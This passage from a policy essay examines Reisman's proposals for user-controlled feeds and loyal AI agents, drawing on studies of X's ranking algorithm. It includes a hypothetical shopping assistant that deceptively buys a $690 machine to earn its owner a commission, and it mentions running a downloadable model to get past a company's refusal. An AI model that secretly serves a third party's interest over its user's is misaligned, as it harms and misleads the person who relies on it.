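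Singh's defence is that even a temporary opening produces new technology. After the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s, patents in the fields where it had been active rose by 19% a year relative to similar fields, according to a study Singh cites. The industry later consolidated again, but by then people had modems and the internet. This is a reasonable argument for competition policy, though Singh admits that cause and effect are hard to prove. It helps Reisman less, because he wants to prevent any single company from arranging what people hear, which requires lasting variety. LLMs make it easier to start a filtering service, so a dominant one would face more challengers, but they do not make users more willing to switch.

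### The QAnon feed

Critics have worried about echo chambers since middleware first attracted attention. In *The Future of Platform Power: Solving for a Moving Target*, Fukuyama (2021) answered several who thought it would fail to stem toxic content and might make it worse. Hogg and colleagues give the example of a "QAnon feed", which would give subscribers a steady supply of the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. A centralised platform shows a warning label to everyone, but under middleware a subscriber would see it only if she had also chosen a fact-checker, and trust in fact-checkers often splits along party lines. Fukuyama accepts that such feeds will appear. He told the panel that false speech is lawful in the United States and that policy should aim only to stop platforms from spreading it artificially.

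Reisman concedes that the filters people choose may sometimes create bubbles, but he expects social mediation to expose people to better options and reputation to draw them towards reliable sources. In the 2023 article he also hopes that many services, each learning from its users' judgements, will together "bend toward quality".

The QAnon feed is a hard test for this because believers have their own mediators and reputations. They discuss each new claim, pass on the ones they find convincing and honour the members who decode the most clues. With Reisman's separate scores for each community, the most committed believers would rank highest in this one. Correction would have to come from outsiders, and a believer who doesn't trust them can set their weight to zero.

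Some of his reply has support. The experiments with Cura, with the customizable news app and with reranked feeds on X suggest that mediated feeds can be healthier and that many people would accept them. The convergence on quality is conjecture. We learn little from the experiments about the minority who would choose the QAnon feed, and nobody has shown that reputations can carry over between communities that despise each other.

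The objection also has a gap, because QAnon grew on platforms that chose people's feeds for them. If believers had to subscribe to the material, fewer people might come across it by chance, but subscribers might become more absorbed in it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. AI adds to the risk because a believer can ask an LLM for every post that supports the theory, without needing an organised provider. A company that sells access to a model might refuse the request, but the believer could run a downloadable model instead.

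Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring "bridging", which means whether a filter shows people posts that appeal across a divide. Filters that score poorly could carry warnings or lose a certificate that platforms require. LLMs could make some of that measurement cheaper. Somebody would still have to set the passing score, and Reisman asks who has the legitimacy to decide what counts as a bridge.

### Harm that the target cannot see

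If a schoolteacher filters out posts that mock her, she still won't know what her pupils have read, even if the filter is a better one. An LLM could reduce this problem in a way older filters couldn't, by summarizing the hidden posts in calm language. The summary might say that sixty people had mocked her since Friday and that one had posted her home address. She could then act on that without reading the posts.

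The address would remain visible to everyone else. If the school's parents shared a filter that hid harassment by default, most of them might never see it, which is the best case for Reisman's idea of community mediation. But the parents who enjoy the campaign would switch the filter off, and they are the most likely to turn up at her house.

Somebody has to remove such a post from the network itself. Reisman told the panel that removals in a shared system should be provisional, with the post held back while its author receives an explanation and can appeal, and with deadlines for a decision. This would work well for the post with the home address, because a post held by mistake can go back up a day later. The operator of a single large platform could do this, but Hogg and colleagues point out that on a federated network such as Mastodon, where many independent servers exchange posts, one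 server cannot control what the others share.

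## Whom AI recommenders and assistants serve

The teacher's filter serves her because she wrote its instructions. A platform can run the same kind of model on the same posts for its own purposes, and she would see only the resulting feed. Reisman (2025) writes in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’* that, like many early pioneers of computing, he had assumed the new tools would serve their individual users. He thinks corporate control of social media and the web spoiled that prospect, and he warns that the same may happen with AI.

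Reisman argues that what people see shapes what they think and do, and that a tool serves whoever sets its objective. The companies that build recommenders and assistants have interests that differ from their users'. AI increases these companies' influence because an assistant can write an answer and act on it, while a recommender can only rank other people's posts. Reisman concludes that who controls these tools is a question of democracy. He expects humanity to make that choice within ten years and fears that it "may soon be too late" to take back control.

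In November 2025 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published Reisman's guest post *Reframing The Future of Free Speech in The Online Era*, in which he renames freedom of impression "freedom of attention". In the version for American Purpose he asks "Who controls your attention?" and describes a recommender as an attention agent that ought to work for the listener. He blames advertising for making it serve the platform instead, and says that merging AI with social media makes this control harder to see.

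### What engagement ranking does

Twitter (now X) let users switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test whether the ranking matched what people wanted. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest from the accounts that person followed. They showed each person both sets shuffled together and asked about each tweet's tone and whether they wanted to see more like it.

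The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the variation among the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile across party lines, each by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Milli and colleagues add that Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the service longer. The interests of the company and its users therefore diverged mainly over political tweets, since ranking served users about as well as chronological order for everything else.

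It is harder to establish whether such a feed changes opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or a ranked feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed.

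Moving people the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had no measurable effect on their opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had the same result, which made ranking look politically harmless. Gauthier and colleagues think the lack of effect is partly due to whom people follow. Newcomers to the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and those accounts would still appear if they switched to a chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

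The experiment supports Reisman's first step, though the shifts were modest, came from one platform in one summer, and seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. It also raises a problem for his remedy, which relies on people's freedom to leave a feed that serves them badly. In this study, leaving the feed didn't reverse the shifts. A middleware service that builds its feed from the accounts a user already follows would still reflect choices that the old recommender had prompted.

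His second step, that a tool serves whoever sets its objective, is a little too simple. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, reports that X's feed amplifies posts at odds with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. This may be because Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the software treats each reply as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. Nobody has yet tested that mechanism directly. If this explanation is right, the result could have come about without anyone at X wanting it. Replies are a crude measure of what the company wants, so a recommender optimized for them can serve its users badly without benefiting its owner much.

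A platform may also be able to treat its users better at little cost. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month study that compared an alternative feed with an engagement-based one and a chronological one. The alternative feed demoted the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured constructive dialogue. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. But advertising revenue depends on the time people spend on a platform, and they can enjoy it just as much while using it less.

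### A language model's design inside the feed

In January 2026 X published the code of a recommender that uses the transformer architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The recommender replaces hand-written rules with scores that an AI model derives from a user's past behaviour. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), it gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. It then predicts how she would react to each post and favours those she would probably like over those that would make her block someone.

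X's recommender differs from Bonsai, where an LLM checks each post against a rule the user has written. X borrowed the design of a language model but trained it on behaviour, and the aim is still to predict engagement. The user can still tell it what she wants only by reacting to posts.

Musk promised to publish updates every four weeks, which should make X's recommender easier to inspect. But researcher Gregor Wiedemann says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it looks. He says earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. A preference that a model learns in training does not appear in the code, so outsiders can find it only by testing the feed. Reisman's worry about opacity seems justified on this point.

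### The assistant with another employer

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks and she asks an AI assistant to replace it for under $800. A $520 machine would meet her needs. The assistant orders one for $690, whose maker pays the assistant's owner a 10% commission. The owner earns $69, and the woman spends $170 more than she needed to.

Manufacturers already pay for prominence in search results. In *AI double agents*, Berens quotes a friend who thinks they will probably pay for an agent's preference too. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that developers and the businesses deploying agents may steer them towards their own interests. There is not yet any requirement to tell users when this happens, or any standard way of doing so.

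Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation, who has written about AI agents with Reisman, distinguishes two qualities that this assistant combines badly. The first is agenticity, a term from a 2023 OpenAI paper, which defined it as the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. Whitt (2024), in *Promoting Two Dimensions of AI Agency*, calls this a measure of capability. The second is agentiality, a term he coined for a measure of the relationship, which is the degree to which the user has actually authorised the system to represent her and it does so ably. Evidence would include her informed consent, a contract, and recourse if the agent fails her.

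The assistant has plenty of agenticity, since it compared the machines, paid for one and booked the delivery. It has little agentiality, because she authorised it to make a purchase but didn't authorise anyone to weigh a commission against her savings. Greater capability makes this worse. A less capable shopping bot would have shown her some sponsored machines that she could ignore, but a more capable one can infer from her messages that she has been taking sheets to a launderette for nine days and will accept almost anything under her limit. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the KnowMeBots*, calls such assistants "double agents", a term borrowed from the security writer Bruce Schneier.

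Whitt argues that the two qualities should rise together, so that an agent may do more for someone only as its relationship with her becomes stronger. By that rule, an assistant with no obligation to her could compare washing machines but shouldn't spend her money. He would have companies voluntarily accept duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Reisman would build on the ACCESS Act, which would impose a strong duty of care on the agents that users appoint. Both proposals go further than requiring disclosure. If the owner had to disclose the $69, she could take it into account only if she read the notice. A duty of loyalty would bar the commission from affecting the assistant's choice.

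### Alignment by negotiation

AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a system act in line with human intentions and values. Usually a developer chooses principles, trains one model to follow them and supplies it to millions of people. Whitt cites a 2024 Google DeepMind paper that treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the user, the assistant, the developer and society. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024), he and Reisman object that no developer can build a single system that serves all interests. They want individuals and communities to have their own agents, each faithful to its user or community, which would negotiate with one another to reach a broader alignment.

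Suppose the woman's new washing machine is cheapest to run at two in the morning, but she lives in a block of flats with thin walls. A developer setting one policy for everyone could forbid washing at night, which would needlessly restrict people in farmhouses, or leave the choice to each user, which would be hard on her neighbours. Under the scheme that Whitt and Reisman propose, her agent would negotiate with the residents' association's agent over her request to run it at two, and they might settle on six. That time would suit the building, and the AI company would not need to know about its thin walls. Masnick similarly argues against a single set of moderation rules because he thinks people can reasonably want different things.

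The outcome of a negotiation depends on who takes part and how well equipped they are. A tenant without an agent gets nothing unless the association represents him, and a household that can afford a stronger agent will tend to get better terms. Bargaining between people has the same fault, which is one reason for laws such as limits on noise at night.

Agents need limits of that kind too, because loyalty to one person can harm another. The parent who mocked the schoolteacher could ask a completely loyal assistant to make the post funnier and send it to more groups. The teacher's agent could not object because it is not part of that conversation. Only the developer, or a law, could make the assistant refuse. Reisman asks for agents that are "responsible" as well as loyal, but someone other than the user has to decide what "responsible" means. The developer's general rules are therefore still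 needed, even if negotiation settles most questions within them.

### A loyal agent and a contradictory user

An agent that does exactly what its user asks may flatter her. Milli and colleagues saw this when they simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side, and the simulated feed contained about as much hostility towards that side as the ranked feed did.

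Twenty tweets are a small pool, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A real agent could search more widely for opponents who are worth reading. A simple change also improved the simulated feed. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke ties at random. When they broke ties against hostile tweets instead, the feed amplified hostility much less and did not show users more of their own side than the other feeds did. The feed still matched users' ratings equally well, because the change affected only tweets they had rated the same. Reisman's social mediation could work in this way, using a community's judgement to choose between posts that the user values equally.

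Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, disputes the usual theory's assumption that the person an agent serves is a single principal with one set of wishes. For example, someone may ask for less politics on Sunday and then read only about politics on Monday night. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how AI could represent people, likewise lists two obstacles to a faithful agent: finding out what a person's often contradictory preferences are, and continuing to honour them over time.

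Reisman says that users should decide what kind of loyalty suits them. This avoids paternalism, but it doesn't tell an agent whether to follow what a user asked for on Sunday or what she does on Monday when the two conflict. Whitt's comparison with doctors suggests a different standard, since a good doctor serves the patient's health and sometimes has to say things the patient would rather not hear. An agent that held to Sunday's instruction could ask the user on Monday whether she had changed her mind. The question would be a nuisance, but an engagement-based recommender would adjust to what she read on Monday without asking.

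### Where Reisman would intervene

He names four places to act, beginning with technology. Agents from different suppliers need common protocols for exchanging data and permissions, so that a person's agent can settle terms with a company's. He sums this up as "Have your AI agent call my AI agent." Whitt wants personal agents to be able to question the systems that institutions use, for instance when a bank's software rejects a loan application. He observes that a personal agent can generally work only on its sponsor's platform. The shopper's agent would be useless if retailers blocked it. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that the law on AI agents will determine whether people regain control online or lose more of it to the platforms.

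Second, Reisman wants regulation that makes AI serve its users first, even against the interests of the company that supplies it, and that requires systems to connect with one another. Third, he wants governments to keep markets open to new suppliers. If the United States fails to do so, he hopes that other countries will build more democratic tools and that people elsewhere will use them to open up closed services. Finally, he wants users and their communities to learn enough about digital tools to demand ones that work for them. He admits that users are "often lazy and careless", but thinks they will adopt something simple from a familiar brand.

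Open protocols and vigilant users won't help much if every agent depends on the same few suppliers. Reisman raised this danger in the notes for his 2024 talk, asking whether large AI models, with their huge data centres and institutional control, would create "new oligarchies". Whitt finds that a handful of companies dominate both the models and the computing equipment they run on, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have benefited from the big companies' investments. Ten competing shopping agents could all run on one company's model. If that model's recommendations were biased towards certain brands, all ten agents would share the bias, and a duty of loyalty might bind only the small firm whose name was on the app.

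Reisman sees some promise in small models that run on a person's own device. His example is Apple, whose small model on the phone can also call on large central ones, which reduces dependence on the central models but doesn't end it. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar go further in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They share his fear that dominant companies will use agents to increase their control over users, and they too want open standards and market regulation. They also call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that companies don't control. Reisman's four points need something like this, because a right to choose one's agent is worth less when one company supplies the model behind every agent.

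Reisman's sense of urgency is most persuasive here. Stanford HAI points out that agents keep a memory across sessions and platforms. After three years an assistant may have stored its user's budget, tastes and family birthdays, and a rival would have to start from nothing unless she could take that record with her. Reisman doesn't say how anyone would recognise when it had become too late. Still, requiring that people can take their records with them is easier before millions have built up years of them.

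### Help with deliberation

The July essay grew out of a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms that the Knight First Amendment Institute held in April 2025. Kevin Feng, one of the speakers, observed that AI is most useful to people who already know what they want, whereas democracy requires finding a way forward when nobody has a definite answer. Another, Spencer Overton, said AI might help opposing groups find common ground, but gave moral and practical reasons for preserving some disagreement. The institute's *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, by Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, treats agents as a possible cure for democracy's troubles as well as a cause, and warns against trusting them to promote democratic values by default.

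Reisman holds that AI may assist deliberation but cannot confer legitimacy, which comes from the people taking part and how they reach a decision. Suppose a town is choosing a new bus route. An AI system could translate and summarise 3,000 comments, and point out that two opposed neighbourhoods would both accept a stop by the hospital. If the council simply adopted whichever route the system calculated that residents would prefer, the buses might run just as well, but the residents would not have made the decision. Those who disliked the route would have no argument to answer, and could vote out only the councillors who had deferred to the system.

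His negotiating agents are in some tension with this principle. He says that AI should never replace human negotiation, yet in his scheme agents negotiate because people lack the time. That hardly matters for a washing machine. But if the residents' agents settled the bus route and everyone approved it with a tap, each person would have consented and hardly anyone would have discussed it. Reisman wants communities involved as well as individuals, and a community could insist on meeting first, but that would take up the sort of time that people use agents to save.
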